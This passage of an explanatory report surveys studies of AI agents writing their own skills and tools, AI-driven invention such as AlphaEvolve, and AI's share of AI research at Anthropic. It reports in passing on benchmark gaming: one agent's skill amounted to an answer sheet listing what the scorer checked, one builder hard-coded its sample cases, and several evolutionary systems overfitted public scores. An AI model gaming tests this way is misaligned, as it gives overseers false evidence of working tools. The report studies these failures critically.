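This comparison favors the human side because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. But that selection can't explain why agents did worse with their own skills than with none.

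The details of the experiment help to explain it. A first agent received the task with the instruction to write skills for it but not to solve it. A second agent, which had seen none of the first one's reasoning, then tried to solve the task with those skills. Li and colleagues read through a dozen of the attempts, chosen because the results differed sharply, and found several kinds of trouble:

- Most of the Codex and Gemini attempts they read never opened the skills at all.
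- In one Claude Code attempt, the first agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its instructions, but left it in a temporary folder because it had orders not to solve the task. Its writing then used up the attempt before the second agent had delivered anything.
- In another task, the first agent wrote as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan used millimetres. The second agent believed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, though every other step was right. The benchmark's designers later decided to accept that reading of the units too, so this example is less damning than it looks.

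The most striking success was suspect because the agent's skill was closer to an answer sheet than a reusable tool. It named the faulty parts of a particular web app and the exact items the scoring program would check.

These examples don't fully account for the losses. A skill that the agent never opens should leave the score unchanged, not lower it by 11 points. Some planned attempts were also missing from the results, but even if Li and colleagues counted them all as failures, that would explain at most about 3 points of the loss for Gemini and 1 for the others.

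An earlier version of SkillsBench reported a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills. The new procedure most likely explains the change. The task format Li and colleagues started from supported only a single continuous session, so they had to develop a new one to run two isolated agents. An agent that uses its own notes in the same session still has access to its earlier reasoning, so poor notes do less harm. But the set of tasks and the models also changed, so the procedure may not be the whole explanation.

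*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested agents that wrote skills and used them within one session. The tasks came from investment management, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Self-written skills raised the average score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while human-curated skills raised it by 0.162. The result for self-written skills is close to the earlier SkillsBench result and supports the idea that the handover between agents caused much of the later loss. Writing the skills also doubled typical token use, from about 20,000 to 40,000, without a clear gain in score.

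Part of the human advantage in FinSkillBench came from working software. The curated skills included tested programs for calculating the best portfolio, and Bek and colleagues withheld these programs from agents that wrote their own skills. The curated skills helped most on these calculations. The comparison therefore shows that a tested program beats improvised notes, which is less surprising than if humans were generally better at writing instructions.

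Agents do better when they test and revise what they write. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that creates a skill while working, tests any code in it, repairs it if the tests fail, and stores it with notes on how it performed. With GPT-5.5, the agent's own skills raised its score on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks from 46.95% to 53.42%. Human-written skills raised it to 59.67%, a gain about twice as large.

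The skills also worked when given to a different agent. Hermes scored 51.90% with the skills that MUSE-Autoskill had made and 48.02% with the human ones. These results would be weaker evidence if an agent had written its skills while attempting the tasks it was later scored on, because skills can then contain answers as well as methods, as the one for the web app did. But the results do show that the skills agents make for themselves don't always worsen their performance.

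### Building from a description

A person who asks for a tool usually describes what it should do and leaves the design open. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can build tools from such descriptions. The model being tested chooses which functions to provide and what inputs they take, and writes the code. A fixed, fairly small model then tries to complete tasks with the resulting tools. The benchmark covers 86 sets of tools, 2,150 tasks and more than 9,000 tests of individual functions.

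Each model worked in two ways. In one, it wrote everything in a single pass. In the other, it could take up to ten steps, run its code, read the errors and fix them.

| Model | Task success, single pass | Task success, with feedback from running the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.372 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.103 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.224 | 0.449 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 | 0.472 |
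| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.181 |

All 14 models in the comparison improved. Much of the gain came from tools that would otherwise not have started. Only 14% of Gemini 3 Flash's single-pass tools ran, compared with 98% after repairs. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction, because the paper's text and results table give different figures for several models. For the largest Qwen3 model with feedback, for example, the success rate is 0.472 in the table and 0.622 in the text.

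A tool that runs may still be wrong. GPT-5.1's score on the strictest tests, which include unusual and invalid inputs, rose only from 0.161 to 0.246. Running code is a good way to find crashes, but a much less reliable way to find plausible wrong answers unless someone has supplied the right answers for comparison.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents the harder task of building other agents, each for one recurring job such as translating scientific PDFs or answering questions from a database. Such an agent is a tool in the sense used here, although it serves a customer and not the system that built it. The builder received a written description and two sample cases, and could test its work on those cases. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases the builder had never seen, which covered parts of the description that the samples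 left out.

The best builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 out of 100 across ten such commissions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.7 and GPT-5.5 only 5.8. Of the 50 agents the five builders made, 20 scored zero. Builders did better at adding features to existing agents, but even there the best average was 31.6.

The builders' own tests gave almost no warning that their agents would do badly on the held-out cases. Eleven agents scored 90 or more on the sample cases at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. One builder had written the two sample cases into its program. A language model that reviewed the code without running it didn't catch the problem either. It gave agents that later scored zero nearly the same marks as the rest, excluding those from the weakest builder, which did badly on both the review and the held-out cases. Yet 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers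 traced failed a basic check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

These scores are harsh, because an agent that does most of a job and then crashes gets zero. They also vary a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 when it added the same feature to a tutoring program three times. The ranking of the builders therefore deserves little weight, since it is mostly based on one attempt per task. The gap between sample cases and held-out cases is more robust. When Wang and colleagues had builders repeat all ten commissions with more time allowed for each case, the averages were 70.3 on sample cases during development and 31.5 on held-out cases.

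### Do timing, feedback and reuse explain the conflict?

The studies disagree about whether agents benefit from their own tools, but they also tested quite different arrangements.

| System or benchmark | When does the agent make the tool? | What can it check the tool against? | Who uses the tool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Beforehand | Six solved examples | A cheaper model, many times | Large gains |
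| Live-SWE-agent | During the task | The task itself | The same agent, then nobody | Gains of 3 to 5 points |
| SMITH | Beforehand | Four solved examples, after training on hidden questions | The same model or others, many times | Gains on unseen tasks |
| MUSE-Autoskill | During the task | Its own tests and trial runs | The same agent or another | Gain of 6 points |
| FinSkillBench | At the start of the task | Little | The same agent, once | No clear effect |
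| SkillsBench | Beforehand | Little, since it must not solve the task | A fresh agent | Losses of 8 to 12 points |
| AgentSWE | Beforehand | Two sample cases | A customer, on new cases | Mostly failure |

Making a tool in advance seems to do harm mainly when it keeps the agent from seeing what a working solution looks like. Live-SWE-agent argues that an agent often can't know which tool it needs until it has started work, as with the catalogue reader. But Cai and colleagues' models and SMITH made their tools beforehand and did well, after seeing solved examples that showed them what kind of problem the tool was for and what a right answer looked like. In SkillsBench, the agent that wrote the instructions could look at the task but was told not to solve it, so it couldn't find out whether its advice worked.

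The evidence is strongest for feedback, because Tool-Genesis compared the same models on the same tasks with and without it. The models with feedback also had more steps in which to think, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of feedback. Builders in AgentSWE had plenty of feedback, but it came from only two cases, and many built agents that fitted those cases and little else. In a follow-up experiment on two of the commissions, providing two sample cases instead of none raised average scores by about 30 points, but providing four brought no further gain and may have done harm on one of them. Some feedback is far better than none, but it has to cover the situations in which people will use the tool. SMITH's training does this deliberately by scoring each tool on questions harder than the ones its maker saw.

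Reuse raises the standard a tool must meet. A script that an agent uses once and discards can have many faults that never show up. A tool for later work has to handle new cases, and its next user has to find it, understand it and know when not to trust it. Either difficulty can make a tool fail without the other. The skills in SkillsBench were for the same task the second agent faced, so they didn't have to cover new cases, but they still failed at the handover to that agent. In AgentSWE, how the customer started the agent was fixed in advance, so the handover was simple, and the new cases caused the failures.

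Whether the tool is a program or a set of instructions may also matter. An agent can run a program and see whether it fails, which it can't do with written instructions. This would explain why self-written text did poorly both for GPT-4 in 2023 and for far stronger models in 2026, while self-written functions did well. The effect is hard to separate from that of feedback, because a program's main advantage is that it can be tested.

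This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it relies on comparing studies that used different models, tasks and scoring. A better experiment would have one model make tools for one set of tasks before, during or after its first attempt at them, both with and without being able to run the tools. It would then score the tools on new tasks.

The evidence is fairly encouraging about the first time the hypothetical agent used its program to clean customer records, because it could run the program and correct the errors it saw. The evidence is less encouraging about later uses, when the saved program has to handle problems that weren't in the first batch. Checking the program against the clerk's hand-cleaned entries would catch failures on those new problems only if somebody kept adding new kinds of record to the entries.

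### Would newer models do better?

Most of these results come from models that newer ones had overtaken by December 2026. Live-SWE-agent used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The SkillsBench test of self-written skills used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest builder in AgentSWE's main comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol. Low scores from these models are weak evidence about what the best agents can do now.

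There is good reason to expect improvement in the programs that an agent writes and tests during a task. GPT-4 could make tools for the half of Cai and colleagues' tasks where GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. On the 50-problem sample in Live-SWE-agent, letting models make tools lowered GPT-5-Nano's score by 30 points, made little difference to GPT-5-Mini's, and raised GPT-5's by 8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 14. More capable models benefited more, at least over this range.

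Instructions written in advance show no such trend. In FinSkillBench, self-written skills raised the score of the older GPT-4.1 from 0.330 to 0.398, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.430 to 0.405 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.534 to 0.488. One possible reason is that a strong model's notes mostly repeat information it already has, so they take time to process and add little. If so, better models will gain from their own notes mainly when the notes record information they could not have had beforehand, such as which attempts failed last time.

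## Can AI invent and build tools that people had not designed?

AI systems have found algorithms and proofs that no person had found, but most of the tools they build still follow known designs. Turning a design into a physical object also still takes factories, laboratories and manual work. Copying, inventing and making a tool are different abilities. A person may be able to copy a corkscrew but not invent one, or design a new one but not be able to make it from steel.

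### Choosing a tool and thinking of one

To separate copying from inventing, psychologists ask children to lift a small bucket out of a tube with only a straight piece of wire, which they need to bend into a hook. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, found that children aged four to seven chose a hook when offered ready-made tools, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to invent one themselves. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports success rates of about 5% for children under five and 50% for eight-year-olds. The children knew from handling the material beforehand that it bends and keeps its shape, and they could make a hook after watching someone else do it, so they seem to have lacked the idea rather than the knowledge or dexterity.

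Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, applied the same distinction to language models. They argued that these models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people have discovered, but that discovering something new requires testing ideas against the world. Building a tool is hard for young children, so the researchers used an easier task, choosing a substitute for a missing tool. In one question, somebody has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and the options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. People associate the lid with the sleeve, but only the pot would help.

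When asked to find a substitute, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. The five language models that Yiu and colleagues tested did much worse and chose the coffee lid, although they did almost as well as people when asked which objects go together.

Later models have overcome much of this weakness. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) posed 20 similar problems, such as digging a hole without a spade, where a table tennis racket would work better than a garden hose. GPT-3.5 did much worse than people, but GPT-4o matched them when it reasoned step by step. *ToolDex* (2026) asked models to list every tool that could do a job, and counted an answer as correct if the list included the tool a person had used. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra all scored 80%. This scoring favours long lists, but it also gives no credit for a workable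 tool that the person didn't use.

*CreativityBench* (2026) tested ten models and found that they often chose a plausible object to use as a tool but missed the part of it that mattered and the physical mechanism. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives the example of a key, which can open a taped box because it has a serrated edge. A model that answers "the key" without identifying the edge may not know how to use it.

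All these tests provide objects that already exist, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether AI can invent. Better evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs by a process modelled on natural selection. It works in a loop:

1. People describe the problem and supply a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
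2. The system selects some of the better programs found so far and asks Google's Gemini models to change them. A fast model tries many ideas, while a stronger one makes fewer but more considered suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the programs with their scores, chooses which ones to vary next, and repeats the process.

The models can make many bad suggestions as long as a few are good, because the evaluator easily discards the bad ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user normally provides the evaluator, so a person still decides what counts as better.

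Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's results. One is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A poor assignment can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it is short enough for engineers to read and debug. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used piece of AI code, up to 32.5% faster, and it sped up part of the code that trains Gemini itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. The system also found better rules for caches, the small stores of data that a computer keeps for quick access. This took two days, whereas earlier work had taken people months.

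AlphaEvolve was less consistent in mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One of the improvements was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. This was a real invention, but a narrower one than the comparison with Strassen suggests, because the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had already described a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that also needs 48. Winograd's method works only if the order in which entries are multiplied doesn't matter. AlphaEvolve's has no such restriction, so it also works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix.

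People also did more of the work than the loop implies. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the constraints and scores that AlphaEvolve needed to reach valid solutions. If a score omits something that matters, the search can find solutions that score well but fail on what was left out.

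The best score also doesn't show whether a program contains a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was to adjust numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Each run had 100 rounds, yet the winning program was typically four to six changes away from the starting one.

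Some of the gains also disappeared on new cases. On programming-contest problems, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30% of the time, meaning they improved their public score without improving their score on hidden tests. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Held-out tests are therefore as necessary for these systems as for agents that make their own tools.

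### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In autumn 2026, an AI result from OpenAI established a limit on all possible methods of multiplying matrices. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach. Strassen lowered the best known upper bound on it from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered it to 2.371. Many expected the true value to be 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

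The first half of the proof, from October, establishes that methods can get as close to an exponent of 9/4 as anyone likes, and other researchers have since reproduced this result. The second half, from November, establishes that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument for the second half, which assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that check whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the networks would become smaller than another proof allows, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

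OpenAI's October proof did not construct an algorithm. A person did that: Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit method, which generalises one of OpenAI's constructions. Suppose a computer has to multiply one polynomial, *A*, by each of *c* + 1 others: *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on up to a last one, *L*. It first forms *c* combinations, *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on, where *z* is the polynomials' variable. It multiplies each combination by *A*, shifts the results and adds them up:

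*A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) + *zA*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃) + … = *AP*₁ − *z*ᶜ*AL*

The middle terms cancel. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap, so the computer can read off *AP*₁ and work out the other products one by one. This gives *c* + 1 products from *c* multiplications, but the combinations are longer than the original polynomials, which uses up the gain. A larger *c* leaves an empty gap between the two remaining terms, and the construction achieves a saving by putting part of another product there.

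Repeating the trick with many variables multiplies the saving, and the method then reaches any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

For *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, slightly better than the record before OpenAI's work. For *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

The method has no practical use at present. Pass calls it "galactic", a term for algorithms that would be faster only on impossibly large problems, because its step count includes an enormous constant factor. If that factor were a trillion, for example, the method would beat the school method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. A single matrix of that size has 10³² entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg has saved more computing, though the theorem is a much deeper result.

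### A compiler built from a known design

AI systems can build much larger tools when people have already worked out the design. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language at Anthropic in early 2026. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can compile the computer game Doom.

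No human assigned the agents' tasks. Each agent picked a problem, claimed it by writing a small text file, fixed it, merged its changes with those of the others, and started again. Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests, but he also prescribed parts of the design. The agents had no internet access, but the model had very likely seen a good deal of C compiler code in training, since programmers have been writing C compilers for about fifty years.

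The project depended on an existing compiler, GCC. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault lay in the files compiled by the new compiler, so each agent could look for different faults. Nobody could have used this method for the first C compiler, because there was no trusted one to compare it with.

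The new compiler also had serious faults. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. One stage of starting Linux on common PC processors has a code limit of 32 kilobytes, but the compiler produced more than 60, so it used GCC for that stage. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

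*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important. That fits this project well. Models released since then would probably write a better compiler, but a better version of a known kind of tool would still be weak evidence that AI can invent new ones.

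### Chips

A chip design resembles software until the chip is manufactured. Engineers describe circuits in a programming language, and other programs can check that two circuits compute the same thing. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code for a circuit that multiplies matrices in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to remove unnecessary bits. Google accepted the new circuit only after it passed correctness tests. By May 2026, the circuit was part of the next generation of TPU silicon.

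Layout, or deciding where to put the parts on a chip, has caused more argument. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could place a chip's large blocks in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human experts. Google later named the system AlphaChip and used it for several generations of TPU. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial layout program and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better.

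Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power. The training objection matters because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be the method's main advantage. But outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on Google's own chips, because those designs were secret. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative, which was the point in dispute.

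AI methods have also designed the logic of whole processors. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a program that generated a processor's circuits in about five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The finished chip ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 486SX from 1991. People had already specified the processor's behaviour by choosing its instructions from a public standard called RISC-V, but the program found the circuitry itself.

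None of these systems made a chip, which takes a factory, usually several months, and engineers to test the result. AI can shorten some of the preparation. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster, but somebody still has to compare a simulation with what a real machine prints. AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%, though the laboratory still has to supply the DNA and run the sequencing machine.

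### Tools for robots

With a robot, an AI could in principle both design a physical tool and use it. *VLMgineer* (2025) gives a task that a robot can't do with its own gripper to a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. The model writes code that describes both a tool and the movements for using it. An evolutionary search then varies the two together, because a tool is useful only if the robot can handle it. On a set of everyday tasks, the resulting tools did better than both existing human-made tools and tools the model designed to human specifications.

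The comparison with human-made tools is less impressive than it sounds because VLMgineer can fit a tool to one robot and one job, whereas a kitchen spatula has to suit many cooks with human hands. Still, VLMgineer also beat the human specifications, which suggests that its search added something people had not specified. It produces only a design, so a person or a machine such as a 3D printer has to make the object.

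Robots also need to recognise when an object already in the room can serve as a tool. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a robot starts with a task it can already do with one object. The system recreates the scene in a simulator, changes the object's physical properties and repeats the task to find out which properties matter. It then looks for another object that has them. This addresses the weakness identified using CreativityBench, because the system tests why the object works instead of relying on a plausible guess. The paper still calls creative tool use by robots "an open problem".

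### Does AI need an automatic score to invent?

Many of these successes depended on automatic scoring of the results, which suggests that AI invents best where such scoring is possible. This is plausible because a system that can reject bad ideas quickly can try many of them. But researchers also choose problems that they can score, which could produce the same pattern. AlphaEvolve, for example, can't run without an automatic evaluator, so it hasn't been tested on problems that lack one.

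A score alone is not enough. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on problems where a computer can score every answer. The problems included finding the shortest route through a set of cities, scheduling jobs on a line of machines, and three industrial problems from an international competition.

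When the agents started with a good existing program, they improved it, and in several cases the gains carried over to new data. When they started from nothing, they beat the human-designed programs on the scheduling problem but fell far behind expert programs on the route problem and two of the industrial problems. Even their improvements to EAX, an advanced program for the route problem, were no larger than those Lv and colleagues got by changing a simple setting. An agent can use scores to compare programs, but they give it little help in coming up with a new one.

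The C compiler is another counterexample. The speed of compiled programs is easy to measure, and Carlini assigned an agent to improve it, but the programs still ran slower than those compiled by GCC with optimisation turned off. The agents did much better on correctness, for which they had many tests that each pointed to a particular fault. Detailed feedback may therefore help agents more than a single score does.

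Mathematics is a counterexample, because AI has found new proofs there without a running score. Lean can check a finished formal proof, but no program can reliably measure how close a half-finished idea is to working. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's model produced 730 manuscripts in 375 series from about 4,000 research questions. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The model may have learned its methods on problems with checkable answers, but it didn't need a score at each step to find new proofs. Checking mattered more afterwards, for deciding which results to trust. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without formal proofs after someone found a sign error.

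Physical tools are harder to score because each real test takes time and materials. Simulated tests take less of both, but the AI system then fits its design to the simulator, and a scoop that works there may bend or slip in a real kitchen.

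## How much of the work of building new AI does AI do?

At the leading companies, AI writes most of the code for new AI systems and runs many of the experiments. People still make most of the decisions about what to try and which results to trust. Estimates of the effect on the pace of progress range from no significant change at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

A new model starts as a long series of small changes to the training data or training method. Somebody proposes a change, somebody writes the code for it, and the team tries it on a small model. If it helps, it goes into the next large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in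 some projects they propose and test ideas. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AISI explains that automating AI research in this way could be self-reinforcing, because each improvement in AI would help with the research behind the next. The institute uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no people. Company executives often use the phrase more loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors.

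### Writing code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. People probably typed only part of the rest, because automatic generators produced some of it.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. When code is easier to produce, people also take on jobs they would have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic lists it among the work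 that would not have happened otherwise, so it did not bring the next model forward by four years.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has considered what an eightfold rise in output could mean if work other than coding holds engineers back. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with his model, but the basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half on planning, discussion and review, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. If coding took no time, the engineer could spend the whole day on the other work, and output would at most double. For output to rise eightfold in this example, the human work behind each line must have fallen by at least three quarters. Either AI has taken over some of the planning and review as well, or people now give each line less thought.

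Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, with good reason. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and warned that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's.

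Claude's code has improved. On the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, its success rate, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Staff disagree on whether other engineers can easily build on Claude's code, though many think it is now about as easy to build on as human code.

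Reading all this code has become a bottleneck, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it goes in. When the company tried this on past changes, the automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. A reviewer from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code may well miss some of the same mistakes.

### Running experiments

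Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

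The number 52 depends heavily on how slow the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't say what a person could reach in a week. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is more informative. It shows very fast improvement on work that suits AI particularly well because it has a fixed goal and an automatic score, much like the problems AlphaEvolve solves.

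A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored on the share it closed of the gap between a lower limit, the weak supervisor's performance, and an upper limit, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the limits were 60 and 80 points, a method that closed 23% of the gap would reach 64.6 points, and one that closed 97% would reach 79.4.

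Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings as they went. The agents worked far more hours than the two researchers, but at about $22 an hour they cost much less than most AI researchers.

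A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents' methods worked very well in the test setting, but a company developing new models needs methods that work outside it. Agents that build tools have the same problem when they fit the tools to a few sample cases. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can carry out a research project, but much weaker evidence that the results will be useful.

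### Choosing what to try and judging results

To test research judgement, Anthropic used real sessions in which its researchers investigated a problem with Claude's help, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November.

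Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone astray, which favours the model. The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, a rough calculation suggests that a model with these win rates would beat the researcher half the time only if researchers took wrong turns at about two moments in three. Most competent researchers presumably go wrong less often. A model could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell good advice from bad.

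Newer models still have trouble with judgement. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. None of the models met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

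In response to the objection that people still do the most important part, Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI system that is bad at choosing problems could still speed up most of the work, and each researcher could direct much more of it.

This describes much AI research reasonably well, but Anthropic's own experience also supports the objection. The company says its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. That makes choosing well among them more valuable, and choosing is the part of research where the evidence of AI's ability is weakest.

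### Obtaining chips and power

Anthropic's June figures do not cover the supply of chips and electricity. AI has helped somewhat here, mostly at Google, where AlphaEvolve improved a chip circuit and the scheduling of jobs in data centres. But factories still have to make the chips, builders have to put up the data centres, and power companies have to connect them. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity grid expansion among the things that could hold back AI progress.

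A shortage of chips also limits how much a company can get from its agents. An agent may be able to write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment needs chips to run on. The agents and the company's customers need chips too.

### How much faster are the models improving?

The share of the work that AI does matters less for forecasting than AI's effect on the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that pace from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

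The public version of METR's report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared progress on this scale since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
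| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

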